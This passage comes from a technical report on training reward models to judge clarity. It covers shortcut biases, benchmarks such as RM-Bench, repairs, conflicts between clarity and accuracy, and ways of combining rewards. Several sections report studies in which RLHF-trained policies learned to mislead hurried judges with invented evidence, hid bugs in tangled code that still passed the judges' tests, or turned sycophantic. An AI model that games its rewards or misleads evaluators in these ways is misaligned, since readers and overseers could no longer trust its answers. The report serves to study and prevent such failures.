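GPT-4 gave the policy trained on the general reward model the highest score of any trained policy, but people ranked it second to last among the seven models they rated, mainly because it was so wordy. Its answers had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60 of training, so some may also have been cut off. GPT-4 rewarded these very long answers even though its criteria asked for concise ones, so putting concision in a rubric does not guarantee that a judge will apply it.

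The human evidence comes from just 150 prompts and four annotators, who also wrote the paper. They didn't see the models' names, but a 710-word answer is easy to spot among much shorter ones. PrefBERT's advantage over the untrained model is also doubtful. Its overall human score of 3.36 is lower than all three of its dataset scores, which range from 3.5 to 3.6, so at least one of the published figures seems to be wrong. The wordy policy's low score is a much larger effect and has no such discrepancy.

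### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can test whether a reward model has learned a shortcut by rewriting an answer so that only the suspected feature changes, then comparing the scores. But a language model asked to add jargon may also improve the grammar or drop a detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting twice. They had the model add the jargon, then remove it, and they compared the two rewrites. Because the same model produced both, they are more likely to share its unintended changes. Someone should still check that both contain the same facts.

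Suppose the plain rewrite is "Warfarin makes your blood slower to clot, and ibuprofen can make your stomach bleed, so taking both can cause serious bleeding," and the technical version is "Warfarin inhibits coagulation, and ibuprofen can cause gastric haemorrhage, so concomitant use can cause serious bleeding." The reward model scores them 1.1 and 1.5. From this gap of 0.4, it predicts that 60% of patients will choose the technical version, but only 4 out of 20 do. A 20% share corresponds to a gap of −1.39, so the reward model overvalues the technical version by about 1.8 points relative to the plain one.

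If 12 out of 20 pharmacists chose the technical version, the reward model's gap of 0.4 would be almost exactly right for them, so the developer needs to collect choices from each audience. A model judge shouldn't replace these readers, since it may have learned the same shortcut or, as in the RL-XAR work, favour model-written text.

The result from one pair could be due to chance, so the developer repeats the test on 200 questions. Several patients judge each pair, and the invented results below count the majority choice.

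| | Patients choose technical | Patients choose plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model scores technical higher | 28 | 68 |
| Reward model scores plain higher | 14 | 90 |

The reward model scores the technical version higher in 96 pairs (48%), while patients choose it in 42 (21%). In 68 pairs only the reward model favours the technical version, and in 14 only patients do. These 82 pairs would split about evenly if the reward model favoured jargon only as often as patients do. The reward model favours the technical version more often by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. Careless choices by patients would push their 21% towards 50%, so the true difference is probably larger.

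The developer then repeats the test for length, lists, bold type and vagueness. The length test needs two longer versions of the answer, one that adds an explanation and one that only repeats information already in the answer.

### Checking pairs of equal length

Rewritten texts are artificial, so the developer should also look at the held-out pairs that judges have already labelled. Splitting these by length costs nothing. Here are invented results for 500 pairs:

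| Which answer judges found clearer | Pairs | Reward model correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The longer one | 250 | 88% |
| The shorter one | 150 | 52% |
| Either, with lengths within 10% of each other | 100 | 66% |
| All pairs | 500 | 73% |

The reward model is right on 73% of pairs overall, but it does little better than chance when the clearer answer is shorter. Its 66% on pairs of equal length is the best estimate of how well it identifies the clearer answer without help from length. It could still be using other shortcuts on those pairs. If one of two 50-word answers is a list, for example, the reward model may score the list higher just because it is a list.

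### What the benchmarks measure

Developers can use public benchmarks instead of building their own pairs. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is one that focuses on style. It has a right and a wrong answer to each question, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with headings or other formatting. Comparing every right answer with every wrong answer gives nine comparisons per question. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, both answers have the same style in "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in "hard" ones.

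The reward model with the highest average accuracy, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, so style changed its accuracy by 42 points. The SOLAR model had the opposite bias. It scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it must have tended to give higher scores to plainer, shorter answers.

In one example, a correct description of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the description wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded far more for adding the clause than for getting the physics right.

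RM-Bench always treats the correct or safe answer as the better one, so it doesn't measure clarity. A reward model trained to judge only clarity should score about 50% on many of the normal comparisons, since changing one word can make a sentence wrong without making it harder to follow. A developer can still use the design by replacing the right and wrong answers with clear and unclear ones that state the same facts.

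*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder general test, on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Except in the ties group, each case has one better answer and three worse ones. None of the six groups tests whether a reward model can tell which of two sound answers a particular reader would understand more easily, so a high score is not evidence that the model can judge clarity.

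### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to delete the pairs from which the reward model learns the shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold type or a list in either answer, the model stopped favouring bold type and lists. But this removed 57% of their data, and the model's accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Balancing removes fewer pairs. If the winner is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, the developer drops 100 of the pairs with a longer winner. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data this way, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely above chance, so the reward model learned almost nothing once length no longer predicted the winner.

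On the Stack Exchange data, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 70% to 61.9%. But the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and model judges preferred them 57% of the time. Held-out pairs usually contain the same shortcut as the training pairs, so a reward model that stops using it can be less accurate on the test and still be better for training. Balancing failed on a third dataset, of synthetic conversations, where the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

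Counterfactual training pairs teach the reward model that a feature shouldn't raise an answer's score. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had much jargon, added jargon to the rejected answer and kept the same winner. Training on 750 of these pairs, plus 250 ordinary examples, reduced how often reward models favoured jargon by 26 percentage points and how often they disagreed with people by 17 points. Disagreement fell by 23 points for vagueness but by only 3 for length, which could easily be chance.

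Their RewardBench scores hardly changed, which the paper presents as a sign that the repair did no harm. That is limited reassurance, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after policy training. Also, the version with jargon loses in every new pair. A reward model meant for pharmacists as well as patients needs some pairs where the reader is described as a pharmacist and the technical version wins.

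*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two outputs, and their sum predicts the judge's choice. An extra term in the loss pushes one output to follow length and the other to have no correlation with it. After training, the developer discards the length output and uses the other as the reward. Zhang and colleagues extended this to formatting, with the following loss:

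loss = ranking loss + λ × ( |corr(q, n)| − corr(s, n) )

Here q is the quality output, s is the style output, and n is the number of bold words or list items. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on q + s, and λ sets the strength of the separation. The rate at which the reward model scored the bold version higher fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the rate for the list version fell from 92.5% to 53%, with no loss of accuracy on the harder chat questions.

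An earlier attempt to separate out bold type reduced accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%. Many training batches had no bold type, because fewer than 2% of answers contained it, and this made the correlation unstable. The researchers fixed the problem by grouping the answers that had bold type and skipping the extra term for batches without it. The method also works only for features a program can count, such as list items, and not for qualities like vagueness.

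A reward model's score can still depend on style even if it is labelled "quality". Liu and colleagues found that the correctness score of the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 reward model clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

Statistical style control leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the comparison instead. Arena uses it to rank chat models. It adds terms for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

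P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + c × L)))

L is how many hundreds of words longer A is, and fitting the formula to many choices gives c and d. Suppose c is 0.2, A is 150 words longer, and the total gap between the answers is 0.5. Length accounts for 0.3 of the gap, which leaves 0.2 for everything else. But if longer answers also tend to explain more, c will include some of the value of the explanations.

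A single value of c also assumes that 100 extra words have the same effect in every answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models an answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as extra inputs, along with whether it was a refusal. Each feature had a weak effect alone, but combinations mattered. For example, a long refusal might annoy readers who would welcome a long explanation, but subtracting a fixed amount per word would penalize both at the same rate.

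### When a list or a longer explanation is clearer

A serious objection to these repairs is that readers may like a list because it makes the answer clearer. In that case, a reward model that is indifferent to lists has lost information about clarity. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results support this objection. Their reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. After the models were trained on pairs in which the structured version always lost, their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The rise could be due to chance, but the models had little bias to repair. Li and colleagues' annotators also often found answers with formatting more readable.

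The objection rules out 50% as a general target, but the reward model may still need correcting, because readers may want lists for some questions and not for others. Suppose 80% of patients choose the list when the answer is a series of steps, such as what to do after missing a dose, and 20% choose it when the answer explains why two drugs don't mix. If the questions are evenly divided between the two kinds, patients choose lists half the time. A reward model that ignores whether an answer is a list would match that average but be wrong about both kinds of question.

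The developer should therefore let readers label the rewritten pairs rather than assume the feature always loses. Having five patients judge each of 200 pairs costs $450 per feature, at 45 cents a judgement. The pairs should include steps and explanations, and the longer versions should include both useful definitions and repetition. The reward model can then learn that explaining INR raises the score and repeating the warning lowers it, which it can't learn from an adjustment for length alone.

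The developer should put some of these pairs in a test set and compare the reward model's judgements with patients' judgements separately for each kind of question. The test should also cover features that the repair didn't target, because OffsetBias showed that reducing one bias can make another worse.

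## Where clarity and accuracy conflict

A reward model can be free of shortcuts, correctly predict which answer patients will find clearer, and still make a policy less accurate. The policy can raise its clarity score by leaving out a qualifying condition, sounding surer than the evidence allows, or reassuring a reader who should be worried. Studies of simplified text, research summaries, and models trained on overall preference, correctness or tone provide evidence for each of these dangers. None of these studies trained a policy on people's judgements of clarity alone, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of a clarity reward.

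### Dropping the exception

The earlier answer for patients begins, "Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin unless your doctor has told you to." Cutting the last seven words makes the sentence easier to read and lowers its Flesch-Kincaid grade from 7.6 to 6.3. But the shorter sentence is wrong for a patient whose doctor has prescribed both drugs, and she may stop taking one of them.

Exceptions are easy to lose because most readers don't need them. Suppose doctors have told one warfarin patient in 50 to take ibuprofen as well. Cutting the exception for that patient gives the other 49 a shorter sentence without removing anything they need. If five of these patients judge the two versions, there is a 90% chance that the exception applies to none of them, and if it applies to one, the other four can outvote her. Hiring more judges doesn't help, since the exception will still matter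 to only about 2% of them. The earlier instruction doesn't help either, because judges who follow it will ignore missing advice unless the gap makes the rest hard to understand.

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) looked for this kind of loss in two datasets of simplified sentences used to train simplification systems. Crowd workers compared each simplified sentence with its original and recorded whether it added, deleted or changed information, and whether it kept the main idea. In Newsela, where professional editors rewrite news stories at several reading levels, 42.9% of the sentences at the simplest level had lost the main idea through deletion, and another 40.8% had lost something smaller. In Wikilarge, which pairs English Wikipedia with its Simple English edition, the figures were 3.5% and 18.0%.

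Simplified Newsela sentences that lost nothing were about as long as the originals on average, while those that lost the main idea were about half as long. But cutting only a few words can also seriously change the meaning. One original sentence allows people to add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, so it appears to allow the additions in the unmodified version too, which the original implicitly forbids.

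The Newsela figures overstate the harm to readers. The editors rewrote whole stories, so a fact missing from one sentence may be in the next. Devaraj and colleagues also use "error" for some changes that would be acceptable in practice. In Agrawal and Carpuat's comprehension test, people answered almost as many questions correctly after reading human simplifications as after reading the originals, so skilled editors can evidently cut a lot without misleading readers.

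Automatic systems also changed facts. Fewer than 1% of the human simplifications lost the main idea by substituting one piece of information for another, but on Newsela an early system called Dress did this in 15.9% of sentences. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, on a reward that combined simplicity, fluency and preservation of meaning. Simplification systems often measure meaning by how similar two texts are, and substitutions barely affect these scores. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol" in the warning, for example, would leave every other word intact. Devaraj and colleagues found that BERTScore, a common similarity measure, had a correlation of −0.75 with the severity of deletions but only −0.13 with the severity of substitutions.

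Better models may well avoid this. T5, a stronger model pretrained on large amounts of text, made no serious substitutions in the Newsela sample. It still deleted the main idea from 26.9% of sentences, but the editors whose work it was trained on did so more often.

A statement can also be false without contradicting the original. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) separates statements that contradict the source from those that contradict general knowledge. For example, "Any amount of paracetamol is safe with warfarin" is false, but nothing in the original answer contradicts it. Someone who compares the new answer with a list of approved facts would notice that the claim isn't on the list.

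### Making the claim broader

When recent chatbots summarise a text, they can keep its main idea but overstate it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

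One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in this group. The summary is easier to read, but it omits the 26-week period, the placebo comparison and the result for body mass index.

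Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, both with a simple request and with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Developers can't assume that a prompt that asks for accuracy will make a model keep the conditions in an answer.

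Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries were broader than the abstract in 22 cases and narrower in two, a split that would be very unlikely by chance. The reported lack of a significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals is therefore less reassuring for this model than it sounds.

Some of these changes are mild. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the study counted the present-tense "does not significantly increase" as a generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, so the percentages are not error rates. The models were asked only to summarise, not to use simple language, so the results show a tendency that a clarity reward might strengthen, but don't measure the effect of such a reward.

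Summaries written by people are the best evidence that shorter text need not be broader. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts wrote for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries. However, the experts were writing for doctors, and a writer addressing patients has more reason to leave out details.

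In the ibuprofen answer, "Ask your pharmacist whether paracetamol would suit you instead" could easily become "Take paracetamol instead". The second version is shorter and easier to act on, but it turns a question for the pharmacist into a recommendation. A content-matched pair would exclude this change, but the policy can still make it during training, and the reward model may score the shorter version higher.

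### Sounding more certain

Removing "can" from "Taking both can cause serious bleeding" gives "Taking both causes serious bleeding". Both versions are clear, but the second overstates the risk, because many people who take both drugs once will not bleed seriously. A judge who considers only clarity has little reason to choose either, so even a slight preference for confident writing could decide which version they label as better.

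In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone also makes judges miss mistakes. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, under hidden instructions to be cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 of these answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

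| Instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates are rough, and the apparent difference in true errors between simple and complex answers could easily be chance.

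Simple language didn't have the same effect as confidence. The crowd workers' rate was about a fifth of the researchers' rate for simple answers and about a quarter for complex ones. This is encouraging for a clarity reward, which should favour short words over technical ones but doesn't need to favour an authoritative manner. A different group's ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Training on overall preference could therefore encourage confident, complicated answers, and a separate reward for clarity might undo some of the complication.

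Reward models can penalize expressions of uncertainty much more heavily than people do. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers began. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that people would choose the plain one.

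The human choices in the reward model's training data were far less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, but the counts don't control for other differences between the texts. A model may hedge when it is more likely to be wrong, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. The reward model also scored only the opening words of each response, without a city name, so the exact gap may not carry over to full answers.

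Later reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every model it tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The paper's method for reducing this bias made the models more favourable to hedges in general, but when a model could already rank the two answers correctly without any hedging, it still preferred the direct version afterwards. This is roughly what a developer wants, since a hedge is useful only when there is uncertainty.

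Hedges can help readers decide which answers to rely on. Zhou and colleagues had people play a game in which an AI agent answered questions about obscure capitals, and the players chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. Without feedback, they relied on about 90% of the plain answers and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones, so they took a plain statement as a sign of confidence. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers and the players got feedback on each choice, they made the right decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds.

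False confidence did lasting damage. In one version of the game, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. His hedges were reliable in the later rounds, but players were still right only 86% of the time. Players who instead saw five needless hedges on correct answers recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 players, and a wrong capital city is less serious than a wrong dose, but the result is a good reason to fear overconfidence more than excessive caution.

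A well-placed hedge can also make an answer clearer, because the writer's degree of certainty is part of the answer's meaning. A patient who reads "I don't know whether your dose of warfarin has changed, so check with your pharmacist" learns what is uncertain and what to do about it. "It may perhaps be advisable to consider avoiding ibuprofen" is vague about an instruction that should be firm. Judges could be instructed to choose the answer that shows the patient what is certain and what needs checking. They would then have a reason to reject the second sentence but not the first.

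### Convincing a judge who has little time

A confident answer can mislead a reader by accident. Training on judges' approval could make this systematic, because a wrong answer that convinces them gets the same reward as a correct one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. For each question about a passage, a policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. Judges then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

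Wen and colleagues trained two policies on the passages, one with a reward model based on general chat preferences and the other with a reward model based on people's evaluations of answers and the arguments for them. For programs, an automatic reward depended on passing the two simplest tests. The table shows how often judges approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

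| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. When the reward was based on evaluations of arguments, judges misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance.

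None of these rewards was for clarity, but a clarity reward could encourage some of the same changes in the arguments. Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so judges could see that something was wrong. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. A judge comparing the two arguments for clarity would probably prefer the consistent one, and would be right to, because judges are told that someone else will check the facts.

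How the policies came to write this way is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they do dispute that these experiments show it happening under ordinary conditions.

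The percentages therefore shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what RLHF normally does. If the bugs affected only the training, though, the judges' mistakes still show that people with little time can approve a wrong answer when it comes with a consistent argument and plausible evidence, however the policy learned to write such answers. The judges used all three minutes before and after training, so they weren't simply trying less hard afterwards.

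### Warmth and agreement

Another danger is that a friendly tone brings agreement with it. Suppose a patient writes, "I took two ibuprofen last night. I'm on warfarin, but I feel fine, so that's OK, isn't it?" A warm answer might begin:

> That sounds like a painful night, and it makes sense that you wanted some relief. Try not to worry.

Nothing here contradicts the pharmacist's list of facts. But the patient will probably take "Try not to worry" to mean that bleeding is unlikely, which the writer can't know.

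*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for rewriting the training answers in a warmer style called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. They also required keeping every factual detail and technical point, adding little length, and introducing no new bullet points or emojis. If the rewrites followed these instructions, missing facts and extra length can't explain the loss of reliability. The models may have become less reliable because they learned to validate users' feelings and then extended this to users' beliefs.

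This result is about tone and doesn't show that a model trained to write more clearly will start agreeing with people. But judges may call the friendlier answer clearer, and training on a clarity reward could magnify even a slight preference of this kind. The developer should therefore run the earlier trial with a friendly opening line before the main collection starts.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. User feedback had favoured flattery. Those users were reacting to whole answers, and an answer that praises a bad plan can please its reader without being clearer than one that criticises it. The episode is therefore a reason not to substitute general satisfaction for clarity judgements, but it is weak evidence about judgements people make under a narrower instruction.

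Warmth and agreement can also be separated in a single answer:

> I'm sorry your back hurts. Feeling fine doesn't rule out bleeding, so don't take any more ibuprofen, and call your pharmacist today. If your stools turn black or you vomit blood, get medical help at once.

This is kind to the patient and still tells her she may be wrong. A developer who wants to reward warmth as well as clarity could include pairs in which the warm answer agrees with a mistaken patient and the plainer one corrects her. Someone with medical knowledge would have to label them, since the patient may not know which answer is wrong.

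### When clearer text is also more accurate

Developers can often make text clearer without giving up accuracy. Text that is hard to follow is also hard to check. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the trained policy wrote less readable code, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the earlier program had a separate function where judges could easily find the mistake. The later program used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the judges wrote.

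The bugs that Chandna and colleagues found may have affected this policy too, so the example can't show how often training produces tangled code. It does show why a developer might reward clarity to protect accuracy. The judges could no longer follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests that the faulty program happened to pass. A reward for readable code would have discouraged the tangled code that hid the mistake.

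The passage task had the opposite result, because flaws in the smoother arguments were harder to spot. Wen and colleagues' judges needed legible answers, and a consistent style alone didn't make answers legible. Asking for easily checked answers may make them less correct, an effect known as the legibility tax, but the tangled program shows that an answer can be hard to check without being any more correct.

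In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers missed most of the factual errors in both simple and complex answers. Plain words did not make errors easy to find, but they don't seem to have made them harder to find either. There was no sign in this experiment that readers will become more gullible if a developer replaces technical language with ordinary words.

Difficult language is not always more precise. "Concomitant use" means the same as "taking both", so the policy can write the latter without depriving a patient of anything. The phrase "best avoided where possible" in the pharmacist's answer is vaguer than "do not take" in the patient's. The attorneys who compared contracts in legalese and plain English considered the plain versions no less enforceable. Some technical terms do add precision, however. "Your INR is in range" refers to a particular test and target, while "your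 blood test is fine" could refer to almost any blood test.

Even the exception in the ibuprofen warning can become clearer and more accurate at once. Two more words rule out the earlier misreading, in which the patient thinks of the doctor who prescribed her warfarin:

> Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin unless your doctor has told you to take both.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives this sentence a grade of 7.8, slightly harder than the original's 7.6, and a judge in a hurry might prefer the version with no exception. But a patient who reads this sentence is less likely to misunderstand who may take ibuprofen, which a comprehension question could confirm.

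## Combining clarity with other rewards during training

Training on clarity alone rewards a model for leaving the exception out of an ibuprofen warning, so a developer has to reward accuracy as well. The developer can add the two scores, give credit for clarity only to answers that pass an accuracy check, or train one model to work out the answer and another to rewrite it clearly.

*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward with no accuracy term. An answer earns points for length (up to 50 words), varied vocabulary and punctuation, and loses points if it has fewer than five words. "Never take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin" and "Always take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin" therefore get the same reward. The paper acknowledges this limitation and relies on the model's earlier training for factual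 accuracy, but the reward can't correct the model if it becomes less accurate during reinforcement learning.

### Adding the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

total = accuracy + w × clarity

Both scores need a known range, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. The developer can fix this by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same question. The clarity score is then the predicted probability that readers would find the answer clearer than the reference.

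Suppose the policy writes two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin. One is correct but dense and has a clarity score of 0.3. The other is wrong but easy to follow and has a clarity score of 0.9. A perfect accuracy checker scores them 1 and 0, while a noisy one scores them 0.9 and 0.7.

| Answer | Total with the perfect checker | Total with the noisy checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct but dense | 1 + 0.3w | 0.9 + 0.3w |
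| Clear but wrong | 0.9w | 0.7 + 0.9w |

With the perfect checker, the wrong answer gets the higher total only if the weight w is above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. With the noisy checker, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer the higher total with the perfect checker, but the wrong answer the higher total with the noisy one.

The upper limit on the clarity weight w is always the gap in accuracy scores divided by the gap in clarity scores. Before choosing w, the developer should measure how much the checker's scores differ between right and wrong answers, especially when the mistake is small but dangerous. If dropping "unless your doctor has told you to" lowers the accuracy score by 0.02 and raises the clarity score by 0.1, the cut increases the combined reward whenever w is above 0.2.

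A third answer that is correct and has a clarity of 0.8 would outscore the wrong one at any weight below 2, even with the noisy checker. The sum therefore does most harm on questions where the policy rarely writes an answer that is both correct and clear. For example, in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, a perfect checker gives them all 0, so only clarity separates them and the policy learns to write clearer wrong answers.

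Lowering the clarity weight w may not help. Some versions of GRPO divide the scores by their spread within the group. When all the answers tie on the main task, this inflates small differences between them, as Clark and colleagues point out for length. If all the answers are equally wrong, for example, w cancels out completely.

Easy rewards can also make a model learn less from hard ones. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes training a model to answer in one language from evidence in English. The researchers started with equal weights for three rewards, then halved the weight for using the right language, because that reward could dominate early training and make the model use the evidence less. A clarity reward could well have the same effect, because a model can learn to shorten its sentences long before it learns a subject such as pharmacology.

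A weighted sum can still raise several qualities at once. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used experts' preferences within 5,651 pairs of reports to train a model that writes a weighted rubric for each research question. They then rewarded a report-writing policy with the weighted average of its scores on the rubric's criteria. Its readability score rose from 44.5 to 50.8 and its depth score from 38.5 to 48.1. But language models gave these scores, and factual accuracy wasn't among the four qualities they scored, so the result can't show whether the reports stayed accurate.

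### Rewarding clarity only in correct answers

A gate gives no credit for clarity unless the answer passes the accuracy check. *StructReward* (2026) uses one to train a model to reason about images and text. An answer earns 0.10 for the right format and 0.25 for a correct final result. Good intermediate steps can add as much as 0.86, but only if the final result is correct, so any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. A developer could replace the score for intermediate steps with a clarity score.

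*Think Right* (2025) reports a similar rule for brevity, giving a length reward only to answers with a correct final result. In an initial experiment, simply favouring shorter reasoning drastically reduced both length and accuracy, so the researchers made the reward fall gently for reasoning slightly longer than the median.

If every answer in a group is wrong, a gated clarity score is zero for all of them. The policy then doesn't learn to make wrong answers clearer, but it also learns nothing about clarity from that question. Most of its training in clear writing therefore comes from questions it already usually answers correctly, although readers may need clear explanations most on the harder ones.

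A gate also needs a pass mark. With the noisy checker's scores of 0.9 and 0.7, a pass mark of 0.8 excludes the wrong answer, but a pass mark of 0.6 lets it through with full credit for clarity. Multiplying the scores avoids the pass mark:

total = accuracy × (1 + w × clarity)

This raises the limit on w in the noisy case from 0.33 to 0.56. Without the 1 in the formula, the clear wrong answer would score higher than the dense correct one, with 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 compared to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

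*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares gating and multiplication for a reward that controls length. The two are equivalent when accuracy can only be 0 or 1. When accuracy scores could fall in between, gates with various pass marks led to worse task scores and answers that were too short, while multiplication shortened answers without lowering the task score. Clarity may behave differently from length, but this result is a good reason to try multiplication first when the accuracy checker gives partial marks.

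### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding accuracy alone can also make text less legible. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with rewards only for correct answers. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

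"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" uses a game between two models to keep solutions checkable. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

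In each round, the researchers first train the verifier, using a Bradley-Terry loss, to score correct solutions above wrong ones. They then train the prover against that verifier. Both models start afresh every round, but the verifier's training data includes solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones. The verifier becomes harder to fool with each round, so a high score becomes better evidence that a solution is correct.

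The researchers compared two rewards for the prover. V is the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ is V minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is wrong and the prover is sneaky.

- Signed relative reward: V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role, −V′ if V′ is above zero and it does not, and −1 if V′ is zero or below.
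- Gated reward: V if the solution fits the role, and −2 if it does not.

Take four solutions from a helpful prover, with invented scores that average 0.4:

| Solution | V | V′ | Signed relative reward | Gated reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and convincing | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
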